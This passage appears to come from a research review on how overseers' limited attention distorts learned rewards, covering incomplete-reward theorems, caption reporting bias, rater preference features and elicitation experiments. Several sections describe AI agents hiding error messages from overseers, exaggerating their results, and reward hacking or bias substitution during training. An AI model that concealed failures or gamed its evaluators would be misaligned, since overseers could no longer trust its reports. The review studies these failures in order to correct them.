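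So far the options have been fixed, but a system in training can change what overseers see. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, using the example of an AI agent that installs software. The agent can send error messages where its overseer never sees them. When no error appears, the overseer can't tell whether the agent never tried to install the software or tried, failed and hid the message.

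Suppose, with invented numbers, that a failed installation is worth −5 and an untouched computer 0. When the person sees no error, she thinks it 90 per cent likely that the agent did nothing. She therefore values what she sees at

$$0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times (-5) = -0.5.$$

A failure scores −5 with a visible message and −0.5 without one, so the agent learns to hide messages. Lang and colleagues prove that when people see only part of what happens, ordinary training favours whatever looks best to them. If this differs from what is actually best, the trained system makes its results look better than they are, uses resources to make a good impression, or does both.

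Xing's inattentive overseer reacts weakly to a difference, whereas the person watching the installation in this model reasons sensibly from what she can see. She goes wrong only because she underestimates how often the agent hides things. Lang and colleagues show that a developer can sometimes recover the true reward by knowing exactly what people believe about the parts they can't see. In other realistic cases, different rewards would produce the same choices, so some ambiguity remains however much data the developer collects.

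### Optimising a reward that leaves something out

If overseers never notice a feature, the learned reward omits it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a system that optimises such a reward. A person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the reward includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the system can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The reward never changes, and the system's only goal is to keep raising it as far as it can.

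Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The reward counts only revenue and engagement, because the other two are hard to measure. Suppose the system starts with little revenue or engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero.

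| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, total value rises along with the reward, as the designer hoped. Later, total value falls below where it began while the reward keeps rising, so a developer who watched only the reward would see steady progress.

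By the first theorem, if the system settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. This is because if any diversity were left, the system could trade a little of it for more revenue.

Reaching the minimum need not be a disaster, as the example shows. The second theorem gives the condition under which the outcome can be arbitrarily bad. For every $u$, the set of possible states whose value is at least $u$ must be closed and bounded, which loosely means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or bad. If this holds and at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough, optimising any incomplete reward eventually pushes total value below any given level. The condition is also necessary for this guarantee.

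A two-attribute case shows what "low enough" means. Let $x$ and $y$ be changes from today's levels, with $x + y \le 0$, and let the total value be

$$U = -e^{-x} - e^{-y}.$$

Each further gain in $x$ or $y$ raises $U$ by less, and each further loss lowers it by more. The reward counts only $x$, so moving units from $y$ to $x$ raises the reward even when it lowers $U$. $U$ is now −2. Moving 5 units lowers it to about −148, and moving 10 lowers it to about −22,026. If $y$ can't fall by more than 5, these moves can't lower $U$ below about −148.

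### Which assumptions carry the conclusion

The theorem applies more directly to omissions and skipped checks than to random errors, because omissions and skipped checks free up words or computation for other uses. A sentence giving the maximum number of doses per day takes up words, as does a question about the child's weight, so training for brevity would tend to remove both if the reward gave them no value. Checking a dose may also take computation that the system could use to polish its style. Misplacing a decimal point doesn't make an answer shorter, so training for brevity doesn't encourage it.

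The theorem also assumes that the reward gives the omitted attributes no weight. Real overseers catch some wrong doses, so the reward model probably gives those attributes some weight, but this may not be enough to prevent a net loss. In the content example, suppose the reward gives diversity and well-being a tenth of their proper weight. The system ends with about 7.0 each for revenue and engagement and 0.7 each for the other two. Total value is 15.5, which is better than 14.1 but still below the starting value of 16.

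The system may also share some of the designer's aims. A language model learns from human writing before anyone trains it on a reward, and it may check doses out of something like habit. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model an agent that divides limited effort between qualities. Each quality has a true weight $w$, and those the reward measures also have a weight $r$ in the reward. The agent acts as though a measured quality had the weight $\lambda r + (1-\lambda)w$ and an unmeasured one had the weight $(1-\lambda)w$, where $\lambda$ is how far the reward rather than the true goal drives its behaviour.

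Suppose an agent has 10 units of effort to divide between writing clearly and checking facts. Both have a true weight of 1, and the quality of each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, so the best division is 5 and 5. If the reward measures only the writing, with $r = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the agent spends 8 units on writing but still spends 2 on checking. Wang and Huang show that a quality the reward does measure can also get too little effort if its weight in the reward is too low. Their model is a more plausible picture of today's chatbots than one in which only the reward drives the system. It supports the weaker conclusion that hidden features get too little effort, by an amount that depends on how strongly the reward drives the system.

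### Stopping early

In the content example, a developer who stopped partway would have gained 4 points. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that the true reward commonly rises and then falls as a system optimises a substitute for it, and derives a rule for when to stop. The developer has to supply a limit on how far the substitute could differ from the true reward. Training then stops before any reward within that limit would start to fall. This protects against the worst case but can give up gains, because most rewards within the limit would have kept rising.

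The limit is hard to set when overseers are inattentive, because a developer who doesn't know that they miss doses will underestimate how far the learned reward could be from the true one, and will stop too late.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about much more capable systems. It proves that, under certain conditions, a fixed reward based on outcomes leads to catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. But even with very little information, some reward, optimised to some limited level, does better than using no information. This result, which the paper calls Goldilocks' Law, doesn't give developers a way to find that level. The main theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, whereas reward models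 are useful because they generalise. The paper extends the proof to groups of similar outcomes and argues that the difficulty remains, but leaves other kinds of generalisation to future work.

Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. This also limits optimisation and would probably preserve some of the model's tendency to give a maximum dose, but it holds back improvements that overseers can judge well.

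### Updating the reward

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is to change the reward as the situation changes. At each step, the person works out which attributes give her the most extra value per unit of resource and puts those in the reward. In the content example, the extra value per unit is $1/(2s)$ for an attribute at level $s$. At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so she should reward the first two. When all four reach 5, the values are equal and she should stop.

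They prove that this method keeps increasing total value as long as the updates are fast compared with the system's changes to the world. The proof also requires that the system not waste resources, because a wasteful one could destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. If the system can also leave every attribute outside the current reward unchanged, updating leads to the best possible state.

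This requires an overseer who can see the current state and knows what matters most in it. Suppose an overseer has complained about length for several rounds, and the answers have become so short that they no longer give a maximum dose. Under the method, she should now start rewarding answers that include it. She can do that only if she notices that the dose is missing, and the business students' lists of objectives suggest that she may not notice.

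Experiments on retraining haven't tested this. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes four rounds of retraining, each using new comparisons of the latest system's answers to train a new reward model. The new reward models were harder to exploit, especially when trained on the comparisons from all earlier rounds together. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some exploitation remained after the fourth. But a larger reward model made the comparisons in place of people, and its scores also served as the true reward, so it could never overlook anything that counted. Human overseers who skip the eleventh paragraph in the first round may skip it in the next three, and each new reward model would have the same gap.

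## What trained models take over from selective reports

So far, the case for step (4), that learned rewards give too little weight to hidden features, has rested mainly on proofs, simulations and worked examples. Models trained on real selective reports provide a more practical test. The largest collections of such reports are image captions, whose writers choose what to mention about a picture. Comparisons of chatbot answers are a smaller test that is closer to oversight.

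### What captions leave out

Someone who posts a photo from a match is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to say that 37 people are standing behind a field. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied how this reporting bias affects vision-language models, which process pictures and text together. They used Gricean maxims and related research to predict that captions would seldom mention positions, numbers, absences or the order of events.

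Caption writers have little reason to give positions. "A cat to the left of a dog" makes one animal seem more important and doesn't make clear whose left the writer means. Counting six cats takes effort, and few readers care whether there are six or seven. Any picture lacks countless things, so nobody writes "there are no parrots" under a photo of a cat and a dog. If a boy is throwing a ball, the writer doesn't say that the ball will come down because that is obvious, and may not know what else happened next.

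To test the prediction, Kamath and colleagues searched training data for phrases such as "left of", "not" and "before". They then read 100 matches of each kind in each data set to exclude phrases such as "jeans under $25". The table gives their estimates of the percentage of texts that really contain each kind of information.

| Data set | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
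| LAION (two billion captions from the web) | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| COCO (captions by paid writers) | 3.7 | 10.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Training data of the model LLaVA-1.5 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Training data of the model Molmo | 2.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 0.3 |

The search covered only four phrases for position, so 0.1 per cent isn't the share of all spatial language in LAION. For comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2 per cent of its captions.

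GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA-1.5's training text, with instructions to include object counts and relative positions. Number words appeared in 12.4 per cent of the texts, but only about half of these were real counts of things in the picture. Many of the others were wrong, as were some of the positions. A developer who asks a model to fill in what people leave out may therefore get false statements.

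### How the models performed

Kamath and colleagues then tested models on pictures with several possible captions, only one of which was correct. In the counting test, the generative models gave a number instead of choosing a caption. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and people scored 100 on every test.

| Model | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 11.1 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
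| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 26.0 | 60.0 | 13.2 | 59.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 61.7 | 48.9 | 28.4 | 74.5 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6 | 83.8 | 41.3 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 90.9 | 22.2 | 95.0 |
| o1 | 97.6 | 88.2 | 64.7 | 97.0 |

The first model in the table is a CLIP-type model, which turns a picture and a caption into two lists of numbers and scores how well they match. The others generate text. The CLIP model did worse than guessing on negation because it scored captions as if the word "not" weren't there. Its results match the make-up of LAION fairly well. It was best, relative to guessing, at counting, the kind of information that appears most often in LAION's captions.

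More data didn't solve the problem for CLIP-type models. Kamath and colleagues compared 32 of them, trained on collections of between 80 million and two billion captions. Larger models and more data sharply reduced errors in recognising objects, but not errors about position or time. The error measure for negation stayed at about 87 per cent. Counting improved, but so slowly that reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computation. Adding translated captions from other languages lowered three of the four scores and raised the fourth, for negation, from 11.5 to 15.5 per cent, which is still worse than guessing.

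Kamath and colleagues explain this by people's habits, which don't change when a developer collects more captions. That can't be the full explanation, because 0.1 per cent of two billion captions is still two million. They also suggest that the training method lets models ignore the rare captions that give a position. A CLIP-type model learns to pick out each picture's caption from many others, and the main objects are usually enough for this. Writers who mention positions or numbers tend to do so after the most salient information, so the model can find the right caption without using those details.

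Later work suggests that the training method matters a great deal. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, tested ten CLIP-type models on photographs of two objects. A simple classifier could tell left from right using the models' numerical representations of the pictures, with 77 to 99 per cent accuracy. But when the models matched pictures to captions in the normal way, they did no better than chance. A search through a million captions found wording that worked for only one of the ten models. Training 24 small models from scratch, some entirely on captions that described relations, didn't fix the problem either, so missing captions can't be the only reason these models confuse left and right. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) makes a similar argument about negation, attributing models' trouble with it partly to how they compare pictures with text.

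### How current models score

Several of the models that Kamath and colleagues tested date from 2024, and newer ones have largely solved the simplest of these tasks. *Lost in Space?* (2026) reports 99.5 per cent for GPT-5 and 99.4 per cent for Qwen3-VL-32B on the same set of position photographs. GPT-4o scored 72.8 per cent in one paper and 91.5 in the other, so the two ran the test differently, but scores this close to 100 leave little doubt that the newer models can do the task. They still make some errors on harder scenes. In *SpatialChain* (2026), Claude 4.6 got 76 per cent of "left of" relations and 83 per cent of "right of" relations right.

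How accurately models count depends on how many objects there are. Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in *Give the Model a Finger*. On photographs with 2 to 10 objects, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact number 92.2 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 74.4 per cent. On photographs with 8 to 80 objects, no model gave the exact number more than 52 per cent of the time when it answered directly.

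Negation remains difficult for smaller open models. *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting* (Cai, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports that three such models answered 65 to 73 per cent of negated questions correctly. Their accuracy rose to between 75 and 79 per cent when the prompt included a one-sentence strategy for handling the negation. The models received no new training, so some of their errors came from how they used what they had already learned.

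So the omissions in captions don't set a permanent limit on what models can do. The companies behind the best models don't publish their training data, so it isn't clear how they overcame these omissions. They may have deliberately collected the missing information, as Molmo's developers did for counting, or found better ways to train. The CLIP results show that adding more of the same selective reports may not help.

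### Asking for what people leave out

If people omit positions and absences because nobody has asked about them, asking should be enough to make them include these details. Kamath and colleagues tested this by paying writers to caption the same 100 COCO pictures under four sets of instructions. Three came from existing datasets, including PixMo, the caption collection behind Molmo. The researchers wrote the fourth, which asked for all four kinds of information. The table shows how many of the 100 captions contained each kind.

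| Instructions | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (none of the four requested) | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (position and number requested) | 17 | 38 | 3 | 0 |
| PixMo (position and number requested) | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
| Kamath and colleagues (all four requested) | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

The effect on negation and time is too large to be due to chance. COCO's instructions tell writers not to describe what might have happened before or after, which helps explain the 2 for time. But writers also mentioned time in at most one caption under the LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo instructions, which simply don't ask for it.

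Asking for one kind of information mostly didn't produce the others. The 12 captions with negation under PixMo's instructions may be an exception, though Kamath and colleagues don't treat them as one. With a longer list of requests, about half the captions still contained no negation, even though it was explicitly requested. Fewer captions also gave positions than under PixMo's shorter list, but that difference is small enough to be chance.

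Requiring longer captions was not a substitute for asking for specific information. Under COCO's instructions, raising the minimum length from 8 words to 50 about doubled the share of captions that gave positions (to 10 of 50) and numbers (to 25 of 50), but none contained negation or temporal language. If the same is true of feedback, an overseer who has to write a longer comment about the painkiller answer might just say more about its length and layout.

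Kamath and colleagues conclude that people leave these things out because of how they communicate, not because the information is hard to put into words. The results support this, but they don't show what the writers were thinking before anyone asked. A writer may have noticed that a chair was empty and thought it not worth mentioning, or she may have looked for something absent only because she was asked. For an overseer, the first would be a reporting problem and the second a problem of attention or recall.

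A small training test suggests that adding examples of what people leave out of captions can help. Kamath and colleagues further trained LLaVA-1.5-13B on about 26,000 examples, 39 per cent of which involved counting, the same share as in the captions written under their instructions. Its counting score rose from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent. The same amount of ordinary data, with 6.9 per cent counting, raised it to 50.7. The 3.7-point difference is about 19 of the 507 test pictures, so this is weak evidence. The extra examples were also questions and answers from an existing data set, not captions written under the new instructions.

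### From captions to rewards

Captions are descriptions, so leaving out a detail isn't a judgement that it doesn't matter. Writers often leave details out because the reader can see the picture. The caption study therefore shows that people omit things that are true, but not that they omit things that are important, since nobody's evaluation of the photo depends on which side the dog is on.

The results apply most directly to methods that train a model to write critiques like a human's. Overseers don't mention correct doses, much as caption writers don't mention absent parrots, so a model that learns from the overseers' critiques gets little practice in checking doses.

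A reward model trained only on pairwise comparisons avoids this problem. Methods that treat an omission as evidence of irrelevance face a worse problem than CLIP does. CLIP learns nothing about position from a caption that doesn't mention it, whereas Peng and colleagues' swapping rule would turn the same omission into a false label.

### What raters reward when nobody supplies a list

Researchers studying what choices reveal usually decide in advance which features to measure, so they can easily miss one. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that finds the features automatically. It converts each answer in a pair to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one list from the other. A small neural network called a *sparse autoencoder* learns to describe each difference using an average of about four out of 32 features. A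 language model names each feature, such as "uses emojis", based on pairs in which it is strong, and another model checks whether the name fits new pairs.

The last step estimates how each feature $j$ affects the choice:

$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \sigma(a + b_j z_j + c\,\ell)$$

Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. The variable $z_j$ is the amount of the feature in A minus the amount in B, and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. The weight $b_j$ is therefore the judgement weight of the feature for the raters as a group, with length held constant.

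Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven data sets: Chatbot Arena, PRISM, HH-RLHF, Community Alignment, PKU-SafeRLHF, the Tulu 3 mixture and a set of Reddit votes. The table shows some of the features they found and the change in win rate associated with each, in percentage points.

| Data set | Feature of the answer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
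| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Community Alignment | Uses paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |

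Some of these features are visible at a glance, as the first premise would predict. A reply that asked for the child's weight before giving a dose would have been at a disadvantage in HH-RLHF. But most of the results have other plausible explanations. Raters may simply like lists. One person in Community Alignment said a list made a planned route easier to read and understand. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 per cent of the raters in that data set prefer paragraphs, and such lasting differences between people look more like taste than a failure to notice something.

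A feature can also correlate with something else that raters care about. Three quarters of the Community Alignment raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmental protection probably doesn't explain the −34 for sustainability. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and found that sustainability had little to do with the questions. The raters were rejecting irrelevant answers. A reward model could still learn to penalise sustainability, even in an answer to someone who asked about it. This distorts the reward, but it can happen even if the raters notice everything.

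Raters' own explanations provide a partial check on the method. A language model compared 5,000 of them with the features the method had found. In 60.4 per cent of cases, the explanation matched at least one of the four features active in the pair being rated, compared with 33.3 per cent for four features chosen at random. So raters often mention things that predict their choices. About four in ten matched none of the four active features, though many explanations were too brief to be informative.

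The method can't show what raters overlooked. It finds only features that vary between the answers, and with only 32 features it would almost certainly miss a rare misplaced decimal point. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, where a hidden error would have been easiest to demonstrate.

### What happens when the labels change

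Movva and colleagues also tested whether a reward model learns the preferences of its raters. Raters in Chatbot Arena strongly disliked refusals. In many cases, one answer properly refused a harmful request and the other complied, and raters mostly chose the one that complied. The researchers trained a reward model on these data, and it scored 8.9 per cent on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25 per cent.

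They then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest and trained the model again. Its safety score rose 37 points to 46.2 per cent, with no detectable loss on the other questions. This is strong evidence that a reward model learns such preferences from the labels, and that a fairly small number of labels can have a large effect. It is weak evidence about salience, because a refusal is obvious and people who ask for something harmful usually want to get it. Closer reading wouldn't change their votes, and the mistake is to use those votes as a guide to safety.

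### Length, formatting and a confident tone

Length had the largest weight of any feature in the PRISM ratings, and for years researchers found that reward models favoured long answers, but that has changed. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem came with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer nearly three times as long. An older model chose correctly more often when the correct answer was padded. Several newer models chose correctly less often when it was padded, sometimes preferring the short wrong answer to the long correct one.

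The developers of the newer models had selected their training data to remove the preference for length. Fein and colleagues think such efforts can go too far. A reward model may therefore now penalize the painkiller answer for its 900 words, which also made the overseer impatient, and still give too little weight to the dose.

Preferences for other visible features remain. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks among the features that can raise a reward model's score. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses Chatbot Arena votes in which people rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting. These votes show that people don't always prefer length and formatting. But they are a one-sided test of reward models, because the set leaves out every vote for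 the longer answer. A model that had learned the voters' average preference exactly would still get many of them wrong.

The preference for a confident tone seems to be the most persistent of these. Fein and colleagues took identical answers and added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some of them. All five models preferred a wrong answer without these words to the same wrong answer with them. When only the correct answer contained the hedge, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent.

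In Movva and colleagues' HH-RLHF results, the feature combines uncertainty with deflecting the question, so the uncertain answers may have lost because they were less useful. Fein and colleagues' test rules out that explanation for its own results, because the rest of the answer was the same and the models were reacting to the hedge itself. But the test doesn't show where the preference came from. Raters may prefer directness itself, or they may take confidence as a sign of knowledge that they have no time to check. PRISM's raters, who often discussed controversial subjects, disliked assertive opinions, so people don't always reward confidence.

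### When training enlarges a small preference

A trained system can also show a strong habit that its raters only slightly preferred. Under the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, the ideal result of training, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, set out, is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau},$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is how likely the original model was to give answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ is how likely the trained one is, $r(y)$ is the reward and $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters choose an answer with headings over an equally good one without them 55 per cent of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the difference in reward is 0.2. If $\tau$ is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of headings by $e^2$, or about 7.4. A system that used headings in half its answers will now use them in 88 per cent. No rater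 overlooked anything, and none had a strong preference.

This doesn't always happen in practice. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with one of the reward models that Fein and colleagues had found to favour confident wrong answers. Without any correction for length, the trained model expressed no more confidence than before, and its accuracy stayed the same.

When Lamparth and colleagues applied their strongest penalty for length, answers shrank from an average of 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words), as intended. But the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open factual questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Lamparth and colleagues point out that penalising length discourages hedging, and that reward models then score the lack of hedging as confidence. They call this *reward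 bias substitution*, because the pressure to exploit one feature has moved to another.

A developer who took the comment "far too long" at face value might add this kind of penalty. The answers would get shorter, and overseers might stop complaining even as the answers became less accurate. The experiment used only one small model and one reward model, with four runs at each setting, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere. But Lamparth and colleagues looked at 30 published attempts to correct biases in learned preferences and found none that reported enough evidence to rule out such a shift. They also prove that no score on a fixed set of test answers can rule it out, so a developer has to examine the answers that the system gives after training.

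### How to isolate salience

To show that salience causes the distortion, an experiment has to change how visible a feature is without changing how much it matters. Researchers could write many medical answers like the painkiller one and put the same dosing error in the first paragraph of some and the eleventh paragraph of others, with error-free copies of both for comparison. One group of overseers would judge the answers unaided, and another would judge them after someone had pointed out the error.

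Suppose the informed overseers deduct three points for the error wherever it appears, while the unaided ones deduct 2.5 points when it is in the first paragraph and 0.2 when it is in the eleventh. The gap of 2.3 points would then be due to visibility. If the informed overseers deducted less for the late error too, perhaps because fewer parents would read that far, its position would also affect its importance, and the researchers would have to allow for this.

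Researchers could then train one reward model on the unaided scores for early errors and another on the unaided scores for late errors, and test both on new answers with errors throughout. If the second model penalised wrong doses much less, it would have learned the overseers' blind spot. If both penalised them equally, the second model's earlier training might have made up for what the overseers missed. Training further copies on the comments as well as the scores would show whether the comments widened or narrowed the gap.

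Formatting needs a slightly different test, because people may reasonably value it. Overseers could compare identical text with and without headings, so that differences in content couldn't explain their choice. They would choose once after a normal reading and again after checking every claim. If they still preferred headings after checking, the preference would probably be real, but if it faded, that would suggest they had been treating headings as a sign of quality. Measuring the preference in the overseers' choices, the reward model and the trained system's answers would then show how much of the system's habit of using headings came from people and how much from training.

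## Asking for feedback in ways that recover what was left out

Caption writers began to mention absences once their instructions asked for them, which gives some support to claim (5), that better elicitation can correct the distortion. But different ways of asking recover different things. Encouraging an overseer to think harder helps only if she can find the missing point herself. If she can't, naming the point still helps, but someone else must have thought of it first.

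### Asking people to think again

People can fail to list what matters to them because they think too *narrowly* or too *shallowly*. Someone thinks too narrowly if she stays with one or two kinds of consideration and never gets to the others, like an overseer who comments only on the length, repetition and headings of the painkiller answer. Giving her category headings should help. An overseer who makes a single remark each about style, accuracy and safety has thought too shallowly, because she stopped before exhausting any of them. Encouragement to keep going should help her.

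In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) looked for both problems by asking students why they had left out some of their own objectives for choosing a poster. Of the 78 who gave usable answers, about 49 per cent described narrow thinking and 36 per cent shallow thinking. These answers are the students' own theories about their thinking, and Nisbett and Wilson gave good reasons not to rely on such theories.

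The researchers also went back to their 2008 data and sorted the objectives into four groups. In the first of those studies, students had thought of an average of 2.60 objectives in their fullest group and 0.58 in their emptiest. The researchers calculated that these figures would have been 1.84 and 1.36 if students had thought of the same proportion of every group. The difference is very weak evidence of narrow thinking, because chance alone can make some groups fuller than others. If a student has 14 relevant objectives in four groups of three or four, and thinks of six at random, her fullest group will contain about 2.5 on average and her emptiest about 0.6.

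In the first experiment, 20 doctoral students listed an average of 7.25 objectives for choosing a dissertation topic. Then, on a page with headings such as "personal objectives after graduating", they added an average of 4.5 more, which they rated about as important as the originals. However, the page gave them both headings and a second chance to list objectives, and either could have helped.

The second experiment gave 158 MBA students only one attempt at listing their objectives for choosing a programme, using one of three forms.

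| Form | Objectives listed | Relevant objectives missed |
|---|---|---|
| Blank lines | 9.2 | 7.9 |
| Category headings | 12.7 | 7.9 |
| Four examples | 10.5 (adjusted for the examples) | 10.8 |

The headings produced longer lists but didn't reduce the number of objectives that students recognised only when they saw a master list. The examples seem to have made the problem worse. Three of the four were the school's reputation, its ranking and its faculty's reputation, so they may have kept students thinking about prestige. A developer who puts "for example, too long or too formal" above a comment box risks the same effect.

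In the third experiment, 295 MBA students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for choosing an internship and then received one of six requests. Five of the requests began with a warning that people typically list fewer than half of their significant objectives at first and that the missing ones are just as important.

| Request | Objectives added | Students who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review your list and add any you missed | 0.55 | 20% |
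| Warning, then add any more | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, then add any more under four headings | 3.56 | 81% |

The warning made a fivefold difference, and adding headings to it did not reliably help further. Most students had apparently stopped because they thought they had finished. Higher targets produced more objectives, but every target came with the warning, so a target might not work without it.

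The students rated the added objectives about as important as the original ones (7.23 and 7.28 out of 9). The warning had just told them to expect this, so the ratings are weaker evidence that the added objectives mattered as much.

A developer could easily adapt the warning, since it requires no knowledge of the subject. The developer might tell overseers on the feedback form that people usually miss about half of the faults they would later call serious, and ask them to look again. Setting a target is riskier, because an answer may have only one fault, whereas anyone choosing an internship has more objectives to find. An overseer who has to name three faults will nitpick, and she might then lower her rating to match her criticisms, since giving reasons can change a judgement.

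### Telling people where to look

Code review offers better evidence on prompts that name a kind of fault. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (*Less is More*, 2022) asked 150 people, most of them professional software engineers, to review code with two planted security faults. One put sensitive user data into an error message, and the other protected passwords with MD5, an algorithm that attackers can break. The table shows how many reviewers found each fault.

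| Instructions | Exposed data | Weak algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security faults | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The same, with a general checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| The same, with a checklist tailored to the code | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

The eightfold increase that Braz and colleagues report is a ratio of odds. One sentence of instruction raised the chance of finding a fault about fifteenfold for the exposed data and threefold for the weak algorithm. A reviewer who hadn't received that instruction explained that they had been "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security".

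The checklists didn't significantly improve on the instruction, even when all seven items applied to the code. Many of those who missed the weak algorithm said they lacked the relevant knowledge, and one had judged MD5 to be a good choice. Because a question can direct attention without supplying knowledge, "Is every dose correct?" will help an overseer more if the form also gives the correct dose.

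This experiment couldn't measure whether directed search makes people miss other faults, because the researchers had tried to remove every other fault from the code. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, did plant other faults. Some of their 85 developers saw an earlier reviewer's comment about a missing value that could crash the program, a type of bug that reviewers seldom check for. Of the 21 who saw the comment, 13 found a second bug of the same type, compared with 2 of the 17 who didn't see it. Those who saw the comment found an unrelated bug somewhat less often (14 of 21 against 14 of 17). That difference could easily be chance ($p = 0.28$), but the groups were too small to rule out a substantial loss.

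The earlier comment made no detectable difference when it concerned a type of bug that reviewers look for anyway. So developers should probably ask about faults that overseers don't normally think of, rather than problems such as length, which overseers will complain about without being asked.

Another approach is to lead reviewers through the material. *Towards debiasing code review support* (2024) describes early tests in which reviewers had little motivation to follow written advice but followed a step-by-step guide to the end without skipping any changes. A form that presented the painkiller answer one paragraph at a time would at least show the overseer the eleventh paragraph. It would take more time, though, and she might no longer notice that the whole answer is too long.

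### When reporting a fault takes work

Asking for more detail can also discourage people from reporting a fault at all. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had supplied the figures themselves and made some of them wrong. Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect.

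Participants given the extra work marked fewer suggestions as incorrect, so they let more wrong figures through but also rejected fewer right ones. They were right 68 per cent of the time overall, against 66 per cent for the others, and this difference disappeared in the regression analysis. The extra work made people less willing to object but no worse at the task.

Whether that is good depends on which mistake does more harm. In medical advice, missing an overdose is far worse than raising a false alarm, so an overseer should be able to flag a paragraph with one click and leave someone else to work out what is wrong. An overseer's silence is also weaker evidence that she found nothing wrong if objecting takes more work.

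A bonus for the most accurate participants made no meaningful difference. The kind of error mattered much more. People caught 82 per cent of figures with spelling-type errors such as confused digits and 77 per cent of those from the wrong row or column, but only 31 per cent of those that broke the reporting rules. The rules were at the bottom of every screen, and the form asked directly whether each figure was correct. So even asking directly about correctness may recover less than a third of the errors that take some understanding to see.

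### Rubrics

Developers of language models have made the checklist part of the reward. A *rubric* is a list of criteria for a task, such as "gives the correct dose for the child's weight", each with a weight. A judge, usually another language model, marks each criterion as met ($s_k = 1$) or not met ($s_k = 0$). If all the weights are positive, the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

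$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a rubric, unlike a pairwise comparison, preserves which criteria an answer met. A rubric also means that someone only has to think of the dose once, and the judge then checks it in every answer.

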